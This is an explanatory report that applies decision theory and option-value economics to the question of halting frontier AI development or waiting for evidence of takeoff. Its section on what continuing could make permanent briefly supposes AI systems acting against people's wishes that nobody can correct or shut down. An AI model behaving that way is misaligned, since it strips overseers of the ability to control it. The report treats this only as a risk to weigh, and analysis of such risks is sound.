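# Halt Now or Wait for Clearer Evidence of AI Takeoff: Irreversibility and the Value of Keeping Options Open

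## The decision and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI development means training AI systems more capable than any that exist. Companies now use their own AI systems to help with this research, and eventually each advance could speed up the next. A government or company that sees signs of this can stop training more capable systems immediately, or continue for a while and wait for more evidence. Stopping could permanently lose some benefits, including the lives that earlier progress would have saved, while continuing could take the world past the last point at which stopping would have helped. Economists and meteorologists have studied similar choices for half a century, mostly in the context of forests, factories and weather forecasts.

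A *halt* is a stop to training more capable frontier models, and is temporary unless stated otherwise. *Waiting* means continuing development for one more period while evidence comes in. Many economists use "waiting" in a way that could refer to a halt, but here it never does.

### Takeoff and its early signs

*Takeoff* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The definition used here is broader, because people may still do part of the research and growth may stop well short of any limit on intelligence. Takeoff also doesn't require a large supply of new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D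 Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware.

The first steps of such a loop already exist. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. It found that the companies routinely use their best models to build the next ones. The participants mainly worried that people would understand and control less of the research, and would have less time to react to what it produced.

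Whether the loop will turn into takeoff is hard to read from its early stages, and simple mathematics shows why. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the usual model, in which the speed of improvement depends on the capability A that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects a real quantity to do that, so another term must eventually limit the growth. The simplest equation with such a term is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which produces an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling K.

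While A is much smaller than K, the extra term has little effect. Suppose A starts at 1 and the ceiling K is 100. When a pure exponential has reached 5, the S-curve has reached 4.8, and the noise in any measure of AI capability would hide the difference. By the time the exponential reaches 100, the S-curve is at 50, but the data that would show such a clear gap arrive late.

Rising growth rates don't prove that capability is heading towards infinity in a finite time either. Ord points out that if some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its growth would take the form e^(0.05t²), which is very fast but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord finds it plausible that growth would climb from the pace of human research to a much higher machine pace, hold there for a time, and then flatten. The opening months of that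 path could look like self-sustaining acceleration or like a short burst. How fast progress appears also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

Ord concludes that, outside the simple model, returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode, in the sense of going to infinity. A decision maker has the more modest task of judging whether a large and dangerous rise is coming, and evidence can shift the odds of that without proving anything about the long run.

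People read the same data in opposite ways. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, and judged that the trend had been exponential since 2019, with any levelling-off far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They meant to show how fragile such forecasts are, and offered no rigorous forecast of their own. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought a run of quick releases might be the start of one but that it was "too early to tell". The workshop participants who held strong views split between rapid acceleration and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will bring the two camps together, because they make different assumptions about how AI research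 works.

### The one-shot cost–loss rule

Whoever has to decide will therefore be working with a probability. Meteorologists have a very small model for acting on one. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain it through the organiser of an event that bad weather would ruin. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather does. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and L if it is bad. With a halt in place of the cancellation, and p for the probability that continued development leads to catastrophe, the outcomes are these:

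| Choice | Cost if development is dangerous (probability p) | Cost if it is safe (probability 1 − p) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | C | C | C |
| Continue | L | 0 | pL |

Halting has the lower average cost when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule to halt when p exceeds C/L. The fraction C/L is the *cost–loss ratio*, the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection prevents.

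Suppose C = 8 and L = 100, in any unit of harm, and p = 0.10. Halting does 8 units of harm, and continuing does 0.10 × 100 = 10 on average. Because p is above the ratio C/L, which is 0.08, the rule favours a halt, though by only 2 units. At p = 0.07 it would favour continuing. If C were larger than L, no probability could justify a halt, since halting would do more harm than the disaster.

C includes the progress that a halt gives up, just as Jewson and colleagues count the lost benefits of a cancelled event as part of its cost, so the zero in the table does not mean that safe AI is worth nothing. The model also assumes that a halt removes the whole loss and that p is well calibrated, so that dangers given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Both assumptions are optimistic in the case of AI.

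A bigger problem is that the model includes only one decision. A government that does not halt this month can still halt next month, with another month of evidence. The one-shot rule gives the same answer whether the next good piece of evidence will arrive in a week or never.

### Deciding again with a better forecast

Jewson and colleagues extend the model to two forecasts. The organiser of a Saturday event sees one forecast on Thursday and a better one on Friday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheap, cancelling on Friday costs more, and a storm on the day costs the most.

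An example with invented figures shows how much the second forecast is worth. The chance of a storm is still 10%, the cancellation fee is still 8 and the loss is still 100. For now, the fee is the same on both days. Friday's forecast predicts a storm 80% of the time when one is coming, and 10% of the time when none is.

Out of a hundred such Thursdays, ten would lead to storms, and Friday's forecast would predict eight of them. The other ninety would lead to good weather, but the forecast would give a false alarm in nine. Eight of the 17 alarms would therefore be real, so the chance of a storm after an alarm is 8/17, or 47%. Two storms would still come in the 83 cases without an alarm, a chance of about 2.4%. Revising a probability in this way is called *Bayesian updating*. The result depends on the starting belief and on how much more likely the evidence is if the storm is coming than if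 it isn't (here, eight times).

An organiser who cancels on Thursday pays 8. One who waits and cancels only after an alarm pays 8 in 17 cases out of 100 and loses 100 in another two, an average of 3.36. The difference of 4.64 is the *value of information*, which is how much one gains on average by seeing evidence before choosing, compared with making the best choice without it. Information has this value only if it could change the decision. If Friday's forecast could move the probability only to 9% or 11%, it would be worth nothing, because both are above 8% and the organiser would cancel either way.

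If the cancellation fee rises overnight, each extra unit on Friday's fee adds 0.17 to the average cost of waiting. Once that fee passes about 35, it is better to cancel on Thursday, even though the forecast is weaker then. A decision maker facing possible AI takeoff has the same trade-off, with an added danger. Saturday's storm cannot strike while the organiser waits overnight, but an AI catastrophe may become unavoidable while people are still gathering evidence about it.

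A step is *irreversible* if undoing it later is impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile. If every step could be undone easily, timing would hardly matter, because one could act on today's best guess and correct it next month. Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming, where a secondary forest may one day grow that looks much the same but differs ecologically. The chapter also stresses that learning is a separate requirement, since there is nothing to gain by delay if we will not know more later.

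### Two opposite meanings of "waiting"

Economists usually use "waiting" to mean putting off an irreversible step. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today yields an expected gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected gain of $386 in today's money. So the firm should wait, which means not building the factory yet.

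In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider the reverse case, in which the irreversible step is the failure to act. An authority decides, period by period, whether to control pollution in a lake. Past some point the trout may never return, even if the pollution stops. If the authority controls pollution now and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume, but if it lets the pollution continue and later learns that the lake was in danger, it can't undo the harm. Fisher and Hanemann call this "the sin of omission rather than commission". Keeping options open here means intervening at once.

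If the fear is that AI development will pass a point of no return, then continuing is the irreversible step, and an economist who recommends "waiting" is recommending a halt. The same advice means continuing if the fear is that a temporary halt will become permanent, because the halt is then the irreversible step. Both fears can be reasonable at once. The OECD chapter notes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming that comes from not spending it may be irreversible too. A general appeal to "the value of waiting" therefore supports neither side until someone says which step cannot be undone. In the rest of this report, "waiting" means continuing development for one more period, and "postponing" refers to what economists call waiting. The organiser who holds off cancelling on Thursday is waiting in this report's sense.

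### Where the idea came from

The formal theory began with the question of whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. They considered a tract that its owner could preserve or develop, where development was permanent and the benefits of each use would become clearer with time. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that he had done this too, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts". Comparing averages ignores the fact that an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later if preservation turns out to be worth little, while an owner who develops it can't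 reverse the decision.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even when they don't particularly dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher called the value these planners leave out *quasi-option value*, because other economists already used "option value" for something that did depend on disliking risk.

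Researchers studying business investment reached a related idea independently. They noticed that a firm that could build a factory is in much the same position as the holder of a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the option's value should be counted as a cost of building. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, brought this work to a wide audience. Fisher argued that this idea and quasi-option value were formally equivalent. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), building on a correction by other economists, showed that they measure different things. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one postpones, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from postponing when one will learn.

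Economists have disputed how widely the 1974 result applies. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) recount in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line. Later authors doubted that it held widely for choices of degree. Narain and colleagues replied that the genuine exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. A choice between halting and continuing for another month is all-or-nothing, so the dispute mainly concerns half-measures such as slower training.

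Two other features of the early models fit AI less well. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that information arrives whatever the decision maker does, but some evidence about AI may appear only if someone builds the more capable system. Also, only development was permanent in the land problem, so the prospect of learning always favoured preservation. When a halt might become permanent and continued development might pass a point of no return, the prospect of learning is a reason against each. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely each step is to become permanent and how much harm would follow.

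## Sorting what each choice would make permanent

*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) uses the geysers of Yellowstone National Park to explain how one choice can leave another open. The geysers could draw visitors or supply heat for power stations. If a legislature protects them, it gives up some electricity, but it can repeal the protection if the country ever needs that electricity badly enough. Building the power stations would eventually lower the underground pressure until the eruptions stopped, and no later law could restart them. Only protection has option value, because it leaves the other choice available.

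With AI, either choice could rule out the other, so the option value of each depends on two probabilities. The *no-return chance*, h, is the probability, given that development is dangerous, that one period of waiting takes the world past the *point of no return*, after which a halt can no longer prevent the catastrophe. The *sticking chance*, s, is the probability that a halt meant to be temporary becomes permanent. We can weigh h against s with a break-even formula, but to estimate either one we need to know what could go wrong and how much of it people could later fix.

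### Permanent losses and lost choices

When Fisher and Krutilla first argued in the 1970s that irreversibility mattered, economists gave them two contradictory answers, Fisher recalls in *Reflections on Irreversibility* (2000). Some said that everything is irreversible because time does not run backwards. Others, probably the majority, said that nothing is, because enough money and skill can undo the effects of any decision or at least provide a substitute. Under either view, all choices fall into the same category, so irreversibility cannot be used to sort them.

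Fisher and Krutilla replied by looking at what happens after a mistake. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month at little cost. One who builds too large a factory may be stuck with it for years, though this will hardly affect society as a whole. The harm also depends on whether substitutes exist. Burning a deposit of coal is irreversible, but other fuels can do the same job. If a dam floods the Grand Canyon, there may be no good substitute.

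MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests judging how reversible an effect is by how much of it would fade once people stopped causing it and how much they could undo by trying. The estimate should also exclude whatever would have happened anyway.

For each consequence, we can ask what people could recover, what recovery would take, and how soon it could happen. We can also ask whether the consequence takes away a later choice, because not every permanent loss does. If a one-month halt leads to the death of someone whom faster progress would have saved, the death is permanent, but the decision maker can still resume development the next month. The death belongs in C, the cost of halting, and also treating it as a lost option would count it twice.

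| Choice | Possible consequence | What people could recover, and how soon | Does it remove the other choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | People lose control of AI systems | Possibly nothing, ever | Yes |
| Continue | Dangerous methods or model weights spread | Not the copies, though defences could reduce the harm over months or years | Partly, since a halt would reach fewer of the people who matter |
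| Continue | Society comes to depend on ever better AI | Most things, over years and at great expense | Partly, since a halt becomes more costly |
| Halt | People die whom progress would have saved | Not their lives, though later patients benefit once progress resumes | No |
| Halt | The country or company that halts loses its lead | Possibly all of it, over months or years, by catching up | No |
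| Halt | The halt becomes a permanent ban | Most later benefits, if a government repeals the ban, perhaps after decades | Yes, until repeal |

### What continuing could make permanent

People would have lost control of AI systems if the systems acted against their wishes and nobody could correct them or shut them down. If the loss were complete, nobody could make the later decision. Environmental cases are rarely that bad. An authority that lets the trout in its lake die out still runs the lake. A partial loss, such as one company losing control of its own systems for a week, might be recoverable by shutting down many computers and whatever depends on them. Recovery probably gets harder as systems become more capable, so during takeoff a mishap that is reversible this month might be permanent a few months later.

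The spread of dangerous technology is hard to undo. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. If the weights are stolen or published, the owner can't recall the copies, just as a journal can't take a method back from people who have read about it. How much of the harm is permanent depends on what would have happened otherwise. If other researchers would have found the same method a year later, publishing it brings the danger forward by a year, and the lasting effect is the harm people do in that year. The spread also weakens any later halt, because a government can order a handful of companies to stop training but would find it much harder to reach everyone who has a copy of a powerful model and wants to improve it.

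Dependence is the easiest of these to reverse. Hospitals or banks that have rebuilt their work around AI could go back to older methods, though they might need years to hire and train people. A halt would spare them most of this because existing models would keep running. Dependence makes a halt harder mainly by raising C. If investors, pension funds and government budgets all count on the next generation of models, each month of a halt costs more. Dependence would be a far bigger obstacle to switching off a system already in use that had turned out to be dangerous.

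### What a halt could make permanent

The most serious certain harm from a halt is the deaths that earlier progress would have prevented. A delayed benefit is easy to confuse with one that is lost for good. Suppose AI would lead to a treatment in 2032 that saves 100,000 people a year, and a one-year halt pushes it back to 2033. Then 100,000 people die who would have lived, and nothing makes up for that. From 2033 on, the treatment saves as many people each year as it would have without the halt. Over the 50 years from 2032, the halt loses 100,000 of the 5 million lives the treatment could have saved, while a permanent ban loses all 5 million.

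The lives lost therefore grow roughly in proportion to the length of the halt. But the delay to the treatment could be shorter than the halt if scientists kept using existing models for medical research, or longer if research teams broke up and needed time to reassemble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate how such losses compare with the risk of catastrophe. With most other goods, a year's delay means that people go without them for a year and lose little else.

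Losing the lead is bad for the country or company that held it, but it matters for the world as a whole only if the new leader is more reckless or would use the power worse. Followers can often catch up because copying is easier than inventing. But if rivals don't halt too and takeoff begins among them, even a gap of a few months might become too large to close.

A permanent ban would be far worse than any of this, so the choice depends heavily on how often temporary stops become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples of both outcomes. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous was also short. Legislators have turned other moratoriums into indefinite bans. The essay's estimate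 that an indefinite AI pause has a 10% to 50% chance of happening is a personal judgment, and the range is wide enough to support either halting now or waiting.

The evidence on laws in general is better. *How long do policy changes matter* follows more than 800 policies that US states have put to close referendums since 1900. Luck largely decides whether a very close measure passes, so comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats is close to a randomised trial. Passing a measure made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. Congressional legislation and referendums in other countries showed similar persistence.

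Fisher and Krutilla counted the protection of Yellowstone as reversible because a legislature can repeal it. The referendum evidence suggests that legislatures often don't use this power, so someone who proposes a temporary halt by statute can't assume that s is small. A halt with a fixed end date might be less likely to become permanent than an ordinary law, because its supporters would have to act to keep it. The evidence is also a problem for opponents of a halt. It suggests that proposals that narrowly fail are much less likely to be in force decades later than those that narrowly pass, so a legislature that votes a halt down this year may not find it easy to pass one the next.

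Even so, the worst outcome of continuing would be harder to reverse than the worst outcome of halting. A ban leaves the knowledge and most of the equipment in place, and a later generation could lift it. If people fully lost control of AI, they couldn't regain it by repealing a law. That doesn't mean such a loss is likely.

### Opposing irreversibilities in climate policy

Climate economists have argued since the 1990s about the conflict in the OECD chapter between warming that may be permanent and spending that may be impossible to recover. The results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry seemed to imply that the prospect of learning more about warming is a reason to emit less greenhouse gas now. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that the same prospect is also a reason to invest less in pollution control now, because the equipment will have been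 wasted if warming turns out to be mild.

In Kolstad's two-period model, either reason can outweigh the other. Fisher explains that the outcome depends on how fast the pollutant decays, how fast the equipment wears out, and how much damage people expect. Kolstad then ran a simulation over many periods and found a clear effect from the sunk equipment and none from the irreversible emissions.

The simulation gave that result because its only limit on reversing emissions never affected planners. The limit was that nobody could emit less than zero in a later year, and planners never wanted to in any scenario. If they had done too little early on, they could make up for it by doing a bit more later. Relatedly, Ulph and Ulph (1997) proved that the prospect of learning is sure to justify lower emissions now if that limit would hold planners back even when they expected to learn nothing. The AI equivalent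 of a limit that has no effect is a month of development after which a halt would still come in time. However irreversible AI progress may be in general, h is zero for such a month, and waiting has not removed any of the decision maker's choices.

The Ulphs also put numbers into a climate model. They report in the working-paper version, *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, that for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less at first. Times Higher Education presented this as a finding that cutting emissions would be economically damaging, which goes further than the calculation. The Ulphs compared the best policy when people expect to learn with the best policy when they don't, and both policies can include cuts.

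Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives an example in which the sunk cost of acting is large. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can end the emissions forever by spending $2 billion. Each ton that has built up currently does $20 of damage a year, and that figure changes unpredictably. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation supports the policy whenever the damage is above $16, and adopting it immediately would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the right to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the country should wait until the damage reaches $32. If the damage figure were twice as volatile, the threshold would be about $60.

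More uncertainty always means more delay in this model, because adopting the policy commits the country to its entire future cost, while another month without it adds only a month's emissions. Pindyck thinks many environmental laws are commitments of this kind, but concedes that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme.

Neither half of that reasoning transfers easily to AI. A government that lifts a halt after a month loses about a month of progress, but one more month of development could do far more than a month's worth of harm if it takes the world past the point of no return. If a halt is very likely to become a permanent ban, however, it is the kind of commitment Pindyck describes, and the argument for postponing it applies. People who reach opposite conclusions from the same theory may be assuming different values of s.

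Later work showed that these results depend heavily on their assumptions. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, note that Kolstad's model assumes equipment lasts forever, and that two other economists reversed his conclusion by assuming it wears out slowly. Fisher and Urvashi Narain instead let the chance of a climate catastrophe rise with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. If nobody can affect that chance, planners should invest less when the money is harder to recover. If emissions increase it, it is unclear whether they should invest more or less, because the investment also makes the catastrophe less likely.

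Fisher and Narain simulated this in 2003 and found that the sunk investment still mattered more. Bretteville and Aaheim explain this result by noting that ten years of emissions hardly change the total amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Torvanger's three-period model gave the opposite result. In an AI takeoff, capabilities could change enormously in one period, so Bretteville and Aaheim's explanation would no longer hold.

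The cost of the later remedy also matters. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) models both irreversibilities together and finds that they cancel out when cleaning up costs about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. If it costs less, a country can pollute more now because cleaning up later will be cheap. At $27.28, the paper's figure from a standard climate model, the country should pollute less than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities. Pommeret and Prieur expect the result to be weaker if the country could adopt a policy more than once. By analogy, the harder a halt would be next year, the less sense it makes to rely on halting then.

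Bretteville and Aaheim, who worked at CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, offer a general test. They separate two costs of a wrong first guess. *Adjustment costs* are the costs of changing course, which arise even if nothing stands in the way. Option value covers the further loss when some limit prevents a full correction, and it is zero if there is no chance of reaching that limit. Early action is the better policy when

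option value of acting early + adjustment costs of having done too little > option value of holding back + adjustment costs of having done too much.

For AI, acting early means a halt. The adjustment costs of doing too little might come from an emergency shutdown and a rushed effort to secure dangerous models. The adjustment costs of doing too much would include restarting research and the benefits delayed in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures that already allow for how likely each mistake is, that the option value of halting is 6 and that of continuing is 4. Comparing only these favors a halt. But suppose wrongly continuing also brings adjustment costs of 1, which halting avoids, and wrongly halting brings adjustment costs of 5, which continuing avoids. The totals are then 7 for halting and 9 for continuing, so continuing is better. Bretteville and Aaheim conclude that neither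 policy can be defended just by pointing to an irreversibility, or even by comparing the two option values.

### The option-value case against early regulation

Some opponents of AI regulation instead use the theory to argue for waiting to pass laws. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators are in much the same position as the firm that could build a factory. They can pass a law now or keep the power to pass it later, when they know more about which problems have appeared. If a new law is hard to repeal, losing that option counts against passing it now. The referendum study supports the premise that laws persist.

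Critics say the risks are too great for this, but Rinehart replies that governments already have plenty of tools. These include more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Rinehart also thinks that the federal government should handle speculative risks, rather than states passing hurried laws, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

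Whether waiting works depends on the harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that not every decision that can be postponed is a real option. The holder must have a credible right to act later, losses in the meantime must be limited, and the later decision must still make a difference. Postponing a state bill on discrimination in hiring software meets these conditions fairly well. Unfair rejections harm applicants, but courts can award compensation and the legislature can act next year.

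A possible loss of control over AI may meet none of them. The loss has no obvious limit, and detection helps only if it comes early enough for someone to respond. Rinehart's existing tools could help if they let officials stop a training run at short notice, but product recalls and consumer protection cases mostly deal with harm after it has happened. So the argument is strong against many early AI laws but weak against a halt, unless the halt is likely to become permanent or h is close to zero.

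It also leaves out what people might learn by acting. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) argues that even people who doubt that humans are warming the planet should want lower emissions, because a cut would help show whether emissions are causing the warming. Raising emissions would also provide evidence, but it is a worse experiment because nobody could take the gas back. A short halt might likewise show a government whether it can enforce one.

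### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

The option argument also has a looser form: AI will change the world greatly, and large changes are hard to reverse, so we should postpone them while we learn. Critics object that, by the same reasoning, people in 1780 should have postponed the industrial revolution and most other material and social progress.

The objection succeeds against the loose form. Nearly all large changes are hard to reverse, so an argument that relies on size alone would justify postponing nearly all of them. But Fisher stresses that an irreversible step can still be worth taking, because irreversibility is only one of the costs and benefits to weigh. Postponing is also worthwhile only if people will know more later, as the OECD chapter stresses, or if the act itself will become more beneficial, as MichaelA adds.

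Britain in 1780 probably met neither condition. Nobody was studying what two centuries of burning coal would do, and no authority could have stopped steam engines across Europe while someone found out. A pause would also have kept the people whom industry eventually made richer poor for longer. A single new mill closed off very few options, and Parliament could still regulate mills decades later, as it did. Some effects lasted, above all the carbon dioxide, but a pause of ten or twenty years would hardly have revealed them.

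Industrialisation went well on the whole, but that doesn't prove that going ahead was wise, because a gamble can pay off and still have been unwise given what people knew when they took it. The stronger reply is that the argument for halting AI depends on there being a specific way in which another period of development could take away the choice to stop, and evidence on its way that could change the decision. For someone who doubts both, option value is no more a reason to halt AI than it was to halt the steam engine.

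## Calculating the value of keeping the choice open

An option value is the difference between what a decision is worth with a later choice open and what it would be worth without that choice. Economists use similar names for several such differences, and mixing them up can give a wrong answer even when the figures are correct. It helps to write down all the values before subtracting, as Traeger does in a model with two periods and one irreversible step.

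### Traeger's two-period model

In the first period, the decision maker either takes the irreversible step, which leaves no choice in the second period, or postpones it and faces the same choice again. Between the periods, the decision maker may learn an uncertain fact, θ, such as whether AI development is dangerous.

Write 1 for taking the step and 0 for not taking it. Then u₁(0) is the first-period payoff from postponing. The second-period payoff from postponing first and taking the step afterwards is u₂(0, 1, θ), which depends on θ. E[ ] means the average over everything θ could be, weighted by probability. Taking the step immediately is worth

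V(now) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

What postponing is worth depends on what the decision maker can do afterwards. With the chance to learn θ and then choose, it is worth

V(learn) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}]

With the chance to choose again, but no new information, it is worth

V(postpone) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}

With no second chance at all, it is worth

V(never) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

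V(learn) and V(postpone) differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. A decision maker who learns θ picks the better action in each case, and we average the results. One who learns nothing has to pick the single action with the better average across all cases.

The quantities that matter for the decision are differences between these totals:

- The *net present value* (NPV) of the step is V(now) − V(never). Ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops here and recommends the step if the figure is positive.
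- The *simple option value* (SOV) is V(postpone) − V(never), the value of being able to take the step later even if nobody learns anything.
- The *quasi-option value* (QOV) is V(learn) − V(postpone), the gain from being able to use future information, given that one has not taken the step.

The SOV can't be negative, because nobody has to use a right to act later. The QOV can't be negative either. Fisher proves this using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Intuitively, someone who learns θ can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

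A decision maker who expects to learn should take the step only if V(now) is greater than V(learn). To get the rule in terms of option values, start with the gap between them, then add and subtract V(postpone) and V(never):

V(learn) − V(now) = [V(learn) − V(postpone)] + [V(postpone) − V(never)] − [V(now) − V(never)]

The bracketed terms are the QOV, the SOV and the NPV, so

V(learn) − V(now) = QOV + SOV − NPV

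The right-hand side is negative exactly when the irreversible step's net present value (NPV) exceeds the sum of the two option values (QOV + SOV), which proves that the step is worth taking only in that case.

### An AI example

This example uses invented figures. Suppose that going ahead with development is irreversible. If development is dangerous, one more period of it is certain to take the world past the point of no return, so h is 1. The decision maker can end a halt at any time, so s is 0. The probability that development is dangerous is 0.1. Going ahead yields −100 if it is dangerous and +12 if it is benign, and never developing yields 0. A one-period halt multiplies all later payoffs by 0.9, because they arrive late and some of the benefits are lost in the meantime. By the second period, everyone knows whether development is dangerous.

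| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 12 | 0.8 |
| Halt, learn the truth, then choose | 0.9 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 12) | 9.72 |
| Halt, learn nothing, then choose | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Halt forever | 0 | 0 |

The NPV of going ahead is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Someone who had to choose once and for all would therefore go ahead, but only just, since they would halt if the probability of danger rose above 10.7%. The SOV is 0.72 − 0 = 0.72, and the QOV is 9.72 − 0.72 = 9.0. Their sum, 9.72, is far more than the NPV of 0.8, so the decision maker should halt.

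All of the QOV comes from the one case in ten in which the evidence prevents a disaster. Without the evidence, a decision-maker would go ahead in the second period and lose 100 in that case, so the QOV is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.0.

We also multiply the catastrophe by 0.9, which may seem odd because it treats a catastrophe as less bad if it happens later, but this doesn't affect the decision. If we leave the catastrophe at −100, going ahead in the second period without new information has an average value of −0.28, so an uninformed decision maker would never do it. The SOV falls to 0 and the QOV rises to 9.72, but their sum stays the same.

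Learning matters much more. If nobody learned anything during a halt, it would be worth 0.72, slightly less than the 0.8 from going ahead at once. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, similarly argues that the case for a pause depends on learning during it, unless people are already very worried. In this example, "very worried" would mean putting the probability of danger above 10.7%, at which point a halt is better even if nobody ever learns more.

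### Why the Dixit–Pindyck value is different

Dixit and Pindyck compare the best that one can do when free to postpone and learn with the best that one can do when the choice is now or never:

Dixit–Pindyck value = max{V(now), V(learn)} − max{V(now), V(never)}

In the AI example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 9.72 − 0.8 = 8.92, slightly less than the QOV of 9.0. The QOV compares an informed halt with an uninformed one, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value compares an informed halt with going ahead, which the decision maker would otherwise have done.

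Fisher argues that the two option values are equivalent by writing both in the same symbols and replacing Dixit and Pindyck's now-or-never refusal with one that still allows an uninformed choice later. Fisher then cancels the remaining terms, which is valid only if the decision maker would postpone the step even without expecting to learn. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out these flaws and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the QOV and the value of postponement apart from any learning. This second part is V(postpone) − V(now), which can be negative. In the AI example it is 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, and adding it to the QOV of 9.0 gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 8.92 again.

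The gap is larger for Pindyck's widget factory. Waiting a year to learn the price is worth $386 and building at once is worth $300, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is $86. A firm that waited but learned nothing would gain the same $300 a year later, which is worth $273 today. The QOV is therefore $386 − $273 = $113, and the $27 difference between the two values is the cost of the delay.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that both sides had considered only part of the problem. Mensink and Requate's formula applies when an uninformed decision maker would take the step at once, as in the AI example. If an uninformed decision maker would postpone, the two values can be equal, as Fisher thought. This happens when being able to take the step later without new information adds no value, so that Traeger's SOV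 is zero.

The QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value both lead to the right decision if each is used with its own rule. Under the first rule, one postpones if the QOV plus the SOV exceeds the NPV. Under the second, one postpones if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive and otherwise follows the sign of the NPV. Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the more direct guide to action, but the QOV and SOV more informative because they show separately what learning and delay contribute. It is worth checking which value a published figure reports, because the label can mislead. For example, the OECD chapter's final formula for "quasi-option value" subtracts the better of the two now-or-never choices, as Dixit and Pindyck do.

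### When the halt is the permanent step

Under the opposite assumptions, a halt is certain to become permanent, so s is 1, and one more period of development is certain to be safe, so h is 0. If development is benign, waiting loses nothing because development is not interrupted. If it turns out to be dangerous, the decision maker halts in time and gets 0. Continuing is therefore worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while halting is worth 0.

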